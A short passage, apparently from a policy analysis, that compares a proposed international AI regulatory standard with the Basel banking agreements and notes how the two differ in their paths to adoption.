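An international standard would fill more of the gap, as the Basel agreements did for banks that operate in many countries. It would also stop foreign developers from avoiding a cost that comes to $800 million a year for a US competitor. But Basel's members supervised bank capital before they agreed on a common minimum, whereas AI regulators would first have to persuade other governments to adopt the requirement.
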